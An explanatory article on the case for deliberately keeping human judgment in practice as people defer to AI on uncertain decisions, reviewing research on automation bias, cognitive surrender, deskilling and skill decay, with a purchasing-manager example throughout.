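# Keeping Human Judgment in Practice When AI Handles Uncertain Decisions

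## What is the argument for deliberately keeping human judgment in practice?

Judgment is deciding what to do when the facts are incomplete, the outcome is uncertain or the goals conflict. People have always sought help with such decisions, mostly from other people. In the past few years, many have begun asking AI systems, chiefly chatbots built on large language models, which answer within seconds and usually recommend something. Some psychologists, engineers and essayists argue that this habit weakens people's ability to decide without the machine, and that people should deliberately maintain that ability even though doing so is slower and less convenient. Engineering psychologists raised the same worry about automated factories and flight decks in the early 1980s.

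A purchasing manager must choose between two suppliers of a component. One is new and would save the firm £40,000 a year, while the other has delivered on time for a decade. Nobody knows how the new supplier would cope with a surge in orders. Working alone, the manager rings two of the new supplier's customers, argues with the head of production over what a week's stoppage would cost, sleeps on it and picks one. With AI, the manager uploads both quotations and reads a recommendation and the reasons for it. The recommendation may well be the better choice. But the manager has not found out what a stoppage would mean to this firm, and after some years of choosing suppliers this way may no longer be much good at finding out.

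### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. AI is taking over ambiguous decisions, or much of the work of making them.
2. People maintain judgment by practising it.
3. Without practice it fades, and often the person does not notice.
4. People will still need it.
5. Ordinary incentives will not preserve it, because delegating pays now and the loss comes later.
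6. So people, schools and employers must preserve it on purpose.

There is recent and fairly good evidence that people bring ambiguous decisions to AI. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) separates requests for a chatbot to choose ("What should my fitness goals be?") from requests for help choosing ("What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?"). The study used about 141,000 messages that 52 American users sent between December 2022 and August 2026 and later donated. Among messages on subjective personal questions, the odds that a given user wanted the chatbot to choose rose by about 40% a year, and participants underestimated how often they did this. However, the researchers had recruited people who already used chatbots for personal matters, and they found no significant change in the overall share of such requests in a larger public collection of conversations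 from 2023 and 2024. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. The evidence from business is weaker. Decision Marketing's *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI* reports that 62% of 200 executives claimed to use AI for most of their decisions, but the survey was by Confluent, a software vendor with an interest in the answer.

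Consulting an AI does not necessarily mean handing the decision over to it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or with no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations were similar to those of the other groups. Human advice made no difference either, so donations may simply be hard to change.

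The claims about practice and fading are empirical too, and most of the later evidence bears on them. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out, in a discussion of medical training, that each act of delegation may be sensible even though together they wear the skill away. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation for why people don't notice the loss. Someone who gives up a task knows that they are out of practice, but a surgeon who operates with an AI assistant is still operating, and the operations go well, so nothing prompts the surgeon to ask how they would go without it. The paper is theoretical and presents this unawareness as a possibility for researchers to test. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) attributes the loss to how much of the thinking people ask the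 assistant to do, rather than to having an assistant at all.

The argument that people will still need human judgment rests on a practical claim and a claim about values. The practical claim is that AI will continue to fail, go offline or meet cases it cannot handle, and that a person will then have to do the task instead. This argument fails if the forecast is wrong, and Macnamara and colleagues accept that maintaining a skill may be unnecessary where AI becomes near perfect in nearly all circumstances. The claim about values does not depend on how accurate AI is. It holds that people should make certain choices themselves even if a machine would choose well. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum argue in MIT Sloan Management Review that judgment has an intrinsic moral dimension, since it draws on empathy and imagination as well as reasoning, and that people who substitute calculation for it risk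 changing their morality.

The claim about incentives is an economic one, and it has some theoretical support. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) derives from a model that people will delegate some decisions even when human input would have improved them. The conclusion also requires an assumption that its defenders seldom state, that the preserved ability is worth the resources needed to preserve it. This depends partly on measurement and partly on what one values, so two people who agree on all five premises could still disagree about it.

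### From control rooms to everyday choices

The classic source is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses plants in the process industries, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge writes that designers of such plants regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually watching the system and taking over when it goes wrong.

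Skills deteriorate when people do not use them, so an expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when they have to take over. A novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target, where an experienced operator would bring it smoothly to the new level with few actions. A takeover also usually comes when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than normal operation. Diagnosis suffers too, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge thought that knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. The automated plants of 1983 were therefore "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

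Monitoring is also difficult. After about half an hour, even a motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display on which little happens. The firm also installs the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, and suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. Operators at one plant Bainbridge knew of had reached a similar view, and switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. Perhaps the final irony, in Bainbridge's view, is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

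Recent writers extend this reasoning from control rooms to ordinary choices. In *The hidden risk of letting AI decide*, the psychologist Joe Árvai breaks a thoughtful decision into three steps: understand the problem, which includes looking for information that challenges one's assumptions; compare several options and be honest about the trade-offs; and delay settling on an answer until that work is done. AI presents an answer without the deliberation, so people don't get to practise any of the steps. In *Is Overreliance on AI Causing Agency Decay?* (2026), Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton School, warns of long-run harm to organisations as well as individuals. In another article, Walther describes the danger as delegating too much "cognitive autonomy".

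The journalist Maggie Jackson (2025) sees a risk to people's tolerance of uncertainty, their capacity to stay with an open question long enough to learn from it. Quick answers work well in predictable settings, but in new ones, she argues, the speed and authoritative look of AI output discourage people from slowing down. In a later essay, Jackson (2026) calls complacency the biggest danger of the coming years and says people build resilience by dealing with errors, detours and frustrations.

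Life choices differ from control-room work more than these essays suggest. An operator who overcorrects sees the output swing within minutes. The purchasing manager eventually learns how the chosen supplier performed but never how the other would have done, and someone who turns down a job may never find out whether that was a mistake. If skill needs feedback as well as use, as Bainbridge believed, making one's own ambiguous decisions may preserve less skill than practice at the controls does. Árvai also says that the three steps are not intuitive for most people. Many may therefore have little skill to lose, and their greater risk would be never acquiring it. Árvai's evidence comes from research on decisions made without AI. Jackson reports that frequent AI users often score lower on tests of critical thinking, but this could also mean that weaker critical thinkers use AI more.

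### Prediction and judgment

Economists have a narrower meaning for judgment, and it helps to show what a person gives up by accepting a recommendation. In the plain version of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, prediction assigns probabilities to outcomes and judgment assigns values to their consequences. The same three economists gave the formal version in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019). A decision-maker picks the action x that maximises

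∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

where θ is the unknown state of the world, F(θ | s) is the probability of each state once a prediction s has arrived, and u(x, θ) is the payoff from taking action x if the state turns out to be θ. Textbooks assume that the decision-maker already knows u. The economists dropped that assumption and defined judgment as the costly work of finding u out.

Suppose an AI system estimates a 10% chance each year that the new supplier will cause a stoppage, and no such risk with the old one. The £40,000 saving is worth taking if a stoppage would cost the firm less than £400,000. If a better forecast lowers the chance to 5%, the threshold rises to £800,000. Neither forecast covers how much a stoppage would cost. An accountant can add up the idle wages, but it is harder to put a figure on breaking a promise to a customer of twenty years.

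In 2019 Agrawal and colleagues assumed that only humans could supply judgment, because AI had no way to infer how much a person values each outcome. Yet a chatbot that recommends the established supplier has implicitly put some value on a stoppage, even if nobody told it how much a stoppage matters to the firm. People can fail to notice that the AI's judgment has replaced their own. One recruiter in *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of recruiters who use generative AI, described a team that adopted an AI-written rubric for scoring candidates without reviewing it, and ranked candidates inappropriately as a result. The team had left the judgment to AI, since the rubric set which qualities counted and by how much.

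Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, places judgment between evaluation and authorisation. Evaluation means scoring or ranking things against a criterion, which machines now do cheaply. Judgment means determining which grounds matter, and authorisation means deciding whether those grounds are enough to commit the organisation. In practice, these stages merge whenever a person accepts the machine's output without thinking about it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the legal case of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, in which the score counted as the decision because the lender simply adopted it.

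When a language model makes the recommendation, the manager does not weigh the decision and so gets little practice at judgment. This is true even if the model exercises no judgment either, which may be the case. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a model's verdicts as predictions of likely text, with no values or stakes behind them.

### Three abilities that come apart

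Most uses of AI involve some cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to avoid mental work one would otherwise do. People also offload work to calculators and shopping lists, and doing so is not in itself harmful. Deskilling, or skill atrophy, is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which people learn it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing these two ideas together in medicine, along with mis-skilling, in which clinicians learn faulty reasoning from incorrect AI output.

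Disputes about keeping human judgment in practice often confuse three abilities that need separate tests. Performance with AI is how well the manager's contracts turn out while the system is running. Unaided performance is how well the manager does the task without AI, which can only be measured by taking the AI away. The ability to catch the AI's errors is whether the manager notices, for example, that a recommendation is based on a delivery record three years out of date. An experimenter has to plant mistakes to test this.

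Good results on one of these are weak evidence about the others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a person is often more capable when working with AI but may be less capable than before when working without it, though the field evidence for that decline rests largely on one disputed study of colonoscopy. Catching errors is a separate ability, and it suffers from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. Macnamara and colleagues observe that this bias ends when the machine is removed, whereas a loss of skill persists. A manager could therefore choose suppliers well alone and still approve bad recommendations from an AI. As Bainbridge's monitor shows, even a skilled person who is trying may not catch errors if the computer works too fast or weighs too many factors for anyone to follow.

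Over-reliance is following AI advice more often than its accuracy, or the person's own interest in staying able to decide without it, justifies. Where answers are right or wrong, researchers can estimate how accurate the advice must be to help. Macnamara and colleagues cite reviews of older automation which found that, at least under heavy workload, it did more harm than good below around 70% accuracy. No such figure exists for personal questions such as whether to leave a marriage, and Cheng and colleagues name the absence of a right answer as one reason why over-reliance on such questions is so hard to study. For these decisions, which are the ones this argument is about, how much reliance is too much depends mostly on the person's interest in staying able to decide.

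### The proposed remedies

Helen Edwards (2026), co-founder of the Artificiality Institute, recommends "protecting the struggle" in education, keeping "parallel systems of thinking" in personal life, and leaving some decisions in organisations unoptimised.

Protected struggle is time set aside to work on a hard problem without AI, or before AI may be used. Bainbridge's hands-on period in each shift is an early industrial form. Parallel personal reasoning means forming and recording one's own answer before or alongside the AI's, which Edwards calls "insurance against a dependency you won't notice". Deliberate inefficiency means choosing a slower or costlier way to work to keep people in practice.

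Edwards defends inefficiency for reasons broader than practice. The essay argues that some ambiguity serves a purpose, and that removing it would destroy what made the work valuable. An academic editorial, *The Effort-Reward Mismatch*, likewise calls for preserving "inefficiency, impasse, and not-knowing" as conditions of understanding. A test of skill would not settle these claims, because they are about what is worth having. The claim about practice is easier to check. If the purchasing manager settles one contract in five without AI, the firm can count the extra days and the worse prices, and after a year or two it can find out whether the manager chooses any better when the system is down.

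## Why do people defer to AI on uncertain questions, and does reasoning first prevent it?

The case for parallel personal reasoning depends on the assumption that seeing an AI's answer changes what a person would otherwise have thought. When questions have right answers, experimenters can test this by giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it, and many do. There is much less evidence on ambiguous decisions, where it is harder to call any answer wrong.

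### How an answer displaces thought

If the purchasing manager reads the AI's recommendation before thinking about the two suppliers, the recommendation becomes the starting point. The manager then looks for problems with the supplier the AI picked instead of asking what could go wrong with each, and moves away from the recommendation only as far as an objection requires. Psychologists call this anchoring. The recommendation is also clear and well organised, and people tend to treat text that is easy to read as more likely to be true. The manager could check it by ringing the new supplier's customers, but those calls are most of the work the AI was supposed to save, and the manager probably won't make them if the contract has to go out by five o'clock.

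The effort of checking is among the most clearly supported of these steps. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more as the output becomes harder to verify.

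Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, offers an untested hypothesis for why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended cases. A doctor can look at the spot the system has flagged on an image, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If the hypothesis is right, AI would also help less with ambiguous decisions such as choosing a supplier, because checking the recommendation requires thinking through the choice oneself.

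### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in all, using seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes quickly to mind. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

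Participants with access to a chatbot could consult it as much or as little as they liked on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each time with a short, confident rationale. In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% of the puzzles where it was set to be right and 31.5% of those where it was set to be wrong, although they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

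The 79.8% figure overstates how much thinking the chatbot displaced. Its wrong answers were the ones that already tempt people, and people working alone missed more than half of the puzzles, so some of those who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Participants in this first experiment also weren't told that the chatbot was wrong about half the time, far more often than people would expect of a commercial product.

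The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They consulted the chatbot slightly less than the other participants did, and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). Across the three experiments, participants who consulted a wrong chatbot rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time. Under time pressure this fell to 6.2%, while more people rejected the advice and then made a mistake of their own. Time pressure seems to have reduced people's ability to find the right answer themselves more than it increased their willingness to follow the chatbot.

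In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. But they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to do without it. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects. The distinction matters for ambiguous decisions because an employer can pay for good results but can rarely say within seconds whether a choice was right.

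People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Those who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were less affected, as were those who scored higher on a short intelligence test.

These results show that many people fail to catch a confident wrong answer to a question they could have worked out themselves. Shaw and Nave interpret the results as evidence for a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation, and Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their view that this system influences today's decisions as much as the other two. Seven puzzles with planted answers cannot establish that it has that much influence.

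### Losing the option of "I don't know"

On an uncertain question, a person has to decide whether they know enough to answer. The purchasing manager might reasonably conclude that nobody can choose yet and ask for another month. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on how AI affects this decision. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and chose details that their language model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

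In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as search summaries now do, and the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%. When no money was at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, against 27.5% for those without it. Since people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, some of them must have accepted a wrong answer from the AI when they had the correct one or could have reached it. Confidence, measured in only one experiment, averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

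Having money at stake made people defer to AI slightly less. In one experiment, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, with a reminder at every question. Among participants with access to AI, those with money at stake asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those with no money at stake. They also declined to answer 8% of the questions, compared with 2%. Participants with the same money at stake but no AI declined to answer 41%.

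Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that having a fluent answer available lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. That fits the data, but none of the experiments varied how fluent the answer was. They acknowledge that trust in the AI would also explain the results. People who think they have just looked up an answer have no reason to say "I don't know", and it is sensible to think this about a film question. When the researchers tried several newer models, the models were often right on all but the hardest question. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that their own model got wrong, but participants could not have known that. It remains to be tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

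The finding is still worrying for ambiguous decisions. A chatbot that recommends a supplier will normally give reasons even if the available facts don't justify a choice. If people take an answer as a sign that the question was answerable, they may commit when it would have been better to wait or find out more.

### Do expertise and training protect people?

Experienced radiologists resist wrong AI advice better than inexperienced ones, but their accuracy still drops sharply. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the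 share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures are a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen in hospitals, because systems in clinical use make far fewer errors and no patient depended on the readings.

Automation bias also includes missing what the machine fails to flag. Sánchez describes a small eye-tracking study of ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they read alone and 39% with the AI. Without a flag, readers had no prompt to look again and nothing specific to question, as they would with a wrong flag.

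In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same incorrect advice harmed doctors' diagnoses about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Much of the deference to AI may therefore reflect how people take advice under uncertainty in general. Older research on human advice, however, mostly found that people give it too little weight. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, when averaging the two views would be more accurate. AI advice might overcome this reluctance because people trust it more, or because researchers have tended to test it on questions where people have little opinion of their own.

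A common proposal is to teach people how AI fails. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half of them, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three cases. Sánchez reports that these physicians reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice.

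The physicians in the trial were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training, even though they knew that language models make mistakes and could choose not to use one. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the damage.

### What workers say about their own thinking

Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory is self-reported. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They gave 936 examples of tasks they had done with it and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. They were less likely to report critical thinking when they were confident that the AI could do the task, and more likely when they were confident in their own ability. Their reasons for not thinking critically included time pressure, a belief that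 checking was outside their job, and difficulty improving an answer in a field they didn't know.

The workers said their effort had moved from producing material to checking it. About a third described comparing the AI's information with outside sources or their own knowledge, but only 23 of the 319 mentioned looking up the references the AI had given.

The survey gives useful evidence about how people see their work, but only weak evidence about how well they think. Confidence in AI was associated with less critical thinking, but people may be confident in AI mainly on routine tasks that need little scrutiny. Workers also judged for themselves whether they had thought critically, answering yes or no after reading examples of what counted. Lee and colleagues point out that someone who uses an AI's draft unedited may have considered it carefully first.

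People are also poor judges of whether AI has affected their thinking. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, compared groups with different access to a chatbot and found that their essays differed markedly, but their ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed. A survey like Lee's could therefore miss a decline in judgment, or show one that had not happened.

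### What a second opinion is worth

A person who forms their own answer first gets some practice and produces a second opinion that can improve on the AI's. How much it improves depends on how accurate the person and the AI are, and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose the manager and the AI each estimate how many days late the new supplier would deliver during a surge in orders. Neither is biased, so their errors average out to zero. The variance, which is the average squared error, is 4 for the manager and 1 for the AI. This means that the manager is typically wrong by about two days and the AI by about one. If the firm gives the manager's estimate a weight of w and the AI's a weight of 1 − w, the variance of the combined estimate is

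V(w) = 4w² + (1 − w)² + 4ρw(1 − w)

where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly. The weight that makes the variance smallest is

w* = (1 − 2ρ) / (5 − 4ρ)

If the manager's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated, the best weight on the manager's estimate is 1/5 and the combined variance is 0.8. This is lower than the AI's variance of 1, even though the manager forecasts much less accurately, because their errors partly cancel. At a correlation of 0.25, the best weight falls to 1/8 and the variance rises to about 0.94. At 0.5, the best weight is zero, and the firm might as well ignore the manager's estimate. Above 0.5, the formula gives a negative weight, so the manager's estimate is useful only for showing which way to correct the AI's.

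In general, the less accurate estimate should get positive weight only if the correlation between the two parties' errors is below the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. Here that ratio is one day to two, or 0.5. If the AI were typically wrong by only half a day, the limit would fall to 0.25. As the AI gets more accurate, a person's judgment therefore has to be more independent of the AI's to add anything to its estimate.

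Reading the AI's answer first tends to destroy this independence. A manager who starts from the AI's reasoning is likely to overlook whatever the AI overlooked, so their errors become correlated and the manager usually adds little. The loss is smaller if the manager already had a figure in mind and only moved it towards the AI's, since anyone who knew the size of the move could undo it. In practice, nobody else knows the size, and often the manager doesn't either. If the manager simply adopts the AI's number, the firm has only the AI's opinion.

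Answering first does not guarantee independence either. If the manager and the AI both work only from the two suppliers' quotations, they may make the same mistake regardless of who answers first. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot's planted errors were the same ones people make unaided, so writing down an answer first would not have prevented the error for everyone. The manager adds most by learning something the AI doesn't know, which is the purpose of calling the supplier's customers.

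The calculation also assumes that there is a true number of days to estimate. When the question is how much a promise to an old customer should matter, "error" can only mean distance from what the firm would endorse on reflection, and the manager may well be closer to that than the AI. Swapping the two variances gives the manager's estimate a weight of 4/5 if the errors are unrelated, and all of the weight if their correlation is 0.5, so the AI's opinion may add little to this part of a decision. Even when the best weight on the manager's estimate is zero, making the estimate may still be worthwhile as practice.

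### Does answering first work?

Cognitive forcing features make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. In an influential experiment, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such features on one-off decisions. According to later papers, the designs included making users wait for the AI's recommendation or commit to a judgment before seeing it. They reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to a summary of the experiment in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026).

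Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants low in need for cognition. People low on this trait were also more easily misled in Shaw and Nave's experiments, so forcing may help them least even though they need it more than others.

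The experiment by Zhi and colleagues, published in March 2026, comes closer to an ambiguous decision. Its 393 participants played city councillors. A company had contaminated the town's water and offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents that varied in relevance and reliability, decided whether to accept the offer, and wrote an essay explaining why. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments, with extra points for citing and assessing sources and deductions for errors and fabrications.

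The researchers randomly varied when a chatbot was available, and whether participants had 10 minutes or 30. These were the average scores:

| Chatbot available | Essay score with 10 minutes | Essay score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The reversal as a whole is statistically solid, but the differences between individual groups at 30 minutes are small enough to be chance. The best comparison is between people who had the chatbot for the first third of the session and people who had it for the last third, because both had it for the same length of time and only the order differed. With 30 minutes, those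 who worked alone first scored 5.77 and those who used the chatbot first scored 4.51, which is suggestive but would need repeating.

As a rough check on independence, Zhi and colleagues also counted the valid arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. People who got the chatbot late made 1.80 more of these arguments with 30 minutes than with 10. The gain was 0.28 for those who had it early and 0.07 for those who had it throughout. Extra time apparently gave people who started with the chatbot few ideas of their own, which would be expected if they had anchored on its replies. Part of the gap may come from the counting method, though, because people with earlier access saw more of the chatbot's arguments and so had fewer left to find themselves. People who share the chatbot's arguments also don't necessarily share its errors.

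People who had the chatbot throughout the 30 minutes remembered less of the documents than those who never had it, and were worse at telling which sources to trust. Both problems would matter to a councillor who had to defend the decision at a public meeting.

Late access to the chatbot didn't raise essay scores above those of people who had no AI, but it made arguments less one-sided. Eight participants who had argued only against the company's offer added about two arguments each in its favour, all of which also appeared in the chatbot's replies. This is a good use of AI on an ambiguous question, since the person already has a view and the AI provides arguments against it. But nearly a third of the group said they had turned to the chatbot for confidence and reassurance, which is a worse use of it.

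### What it costs, and whether it lasts

Reasoning first can lower scores when time is short. The late-access group had the lowest scores at 10 minutes, and 38% of them reported that they couldn't use the chatbot effectively in the time they had left. In a pilot with no time limit, people took about 20 minutes to do the task. An employer who wants staff to think first therefore has to give them enough time. How much extra time they need is unclear, because everyone in the main experiment had to work until time ran out.

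Users' satisfaction is a poor guide to which design best reduces over-reliance on AI. Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Before seeing the draft, one group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another answered what-if questions about changing a key step, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most without adding mental effort, but participants found the what-if questions more helpful. Asking both kinds was no improvement. Participants did not form their own answer before the AI produced its plan, so this remedy differs from parallel personal reasoning. It might suit decisions too small or urgent for someone to think through alone first.

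These experiments measured how people handled the task in front of them, sometimes with a short test afterwards, so they don't show that answering first preserves skill over months. The nearest hint is a mathematics teaching experiment by Kumar and colleagues, cited by Zhi and colleagues, in which a language model's explanations helped students most on a later test if they had first tried the problems themselves. But those students were acquiring a skill, on problems with right answers, while the purchasing manager needs to know whether writing down a choice before each consultation is enough practice to keep an existing skill.

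## How do skills fade without practice, and what did earlier automation do to them?

Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have studied how skills fade, usually by training people to do a task, stopping their practice, and testing them again days or months later. Automation rarely ends practice so completely, because the operator still watches the machine do the task. The best evidence on what happens when a machine takes over only part of the work comes from airline pilots, accountants, drivers and schoolchildren.

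### How quickly skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles. They expressed each loss as an effect size:

d = (average score after the gap − average score at the end of training) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores differ from one another. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of −1 means the average person now does worse than about 84% of people did when training ended. Across all the gaps, the average d was −0.95.

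*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reran the analysis on studies from the same period, but only for skills that involve movement. The table shows the average loss in each analysis, with the number of results in brackets. Tatel's figures are for loss of accuracy.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, skills involving movement |
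|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

Neither column falls smoothly, partly because each row combines different studies of different tasks and some rows contain very few results. In both analyses, people who have not used a skill for six months or more have usually lost a good deal of it, but the results for the first week differ sharply.

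The published version of Tatel's project, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. It estimates that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of their training gains after about six and a half months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. Long gaps are still rare in this research. Of the 493 gaps Tatel counted, 44% were shorter than a week and only 14 gaps were longer than a year.

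The rate also depends on which studies go into the average. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which covered only training relevant to organisations, found a smaller average loss (−0.38) and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the time without practice. None of these rates is therefore a reliable forecast of how quickly a purchasing manager's skills would fade.

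### Which skills last, and how they come back

Arthur and colleagues found that people lost less skill on physical tasks (−0.75) than on cognitive ones (−1.15), which included problem solving and decision making. Some earlier researchers had expected the opposite, because people can rehearse a cognitive task mentally. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people did this, so their result describes people who stop both doing the task and thinking about it. A manager who argues with each of the AI's recommendations may be getting some rehearsal, unlike one who just approves them.

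Accuracy declined about three times as much as speed (−1.00 against −0.32). If that holds for individuals, someone returning to a task may work at nearly their old pace and not realise they are making more mistakes.

Earlier reviews named overlearning, which means continuing to practise a task after learning it, as the most important protection against skill loss. In their 1998 analysis, Arthur and colleagues found only a weak effect, but few of the studies reported how much overlearning took place, and those that did covered a narrow range. Earlier reviews also concluded that people forget fixed sequences, such as preflight checks, sooner than continuous tasks, such as tracking a target. Arthur and colleagues found the reverse, probably because most of the continuous tasks in their analysis were cognitive.

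People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, an effect psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the 1880s and call savings. How much faster depends on the skill, and there is much less research on recovering skills than on losing them. Tatel points out that retention tests often measure both, since a person who gets several attempts is relearning during the test. Tatel also cites research on soldiers who operated tank guns and missile launchers, in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore lost skills. A short refresher may be enough when a skill is only rusty, but it may not restore a complex one.

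### Why judgment is a special case

Almost all of this research uses tasks that an experimenter can score. Judgment often can't be scored, and it may never have been a skill. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein, also a psychologist, for studying how firefighters and other professionals decide well under pressure. In a joint 2009 paper on when to trust an expert's intuition, they agreed that the environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and that the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters largely meet these conditions, while people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts largely don't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their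 intuition is sound.

Choosing suppliers falls in between. The purchasing manager learns within weeks whether a delivery was late, and after some years may be good at spotting firms that will miss their dates. Production stoppages are rare and have many causes, so the manager's hunches about them may never have been better than chance. If so, AI has no skill at predicting stoppages to erode, but it could still erode useful habits, such as calling a supplier's other customers or asking the production team what a stoppage would cost.

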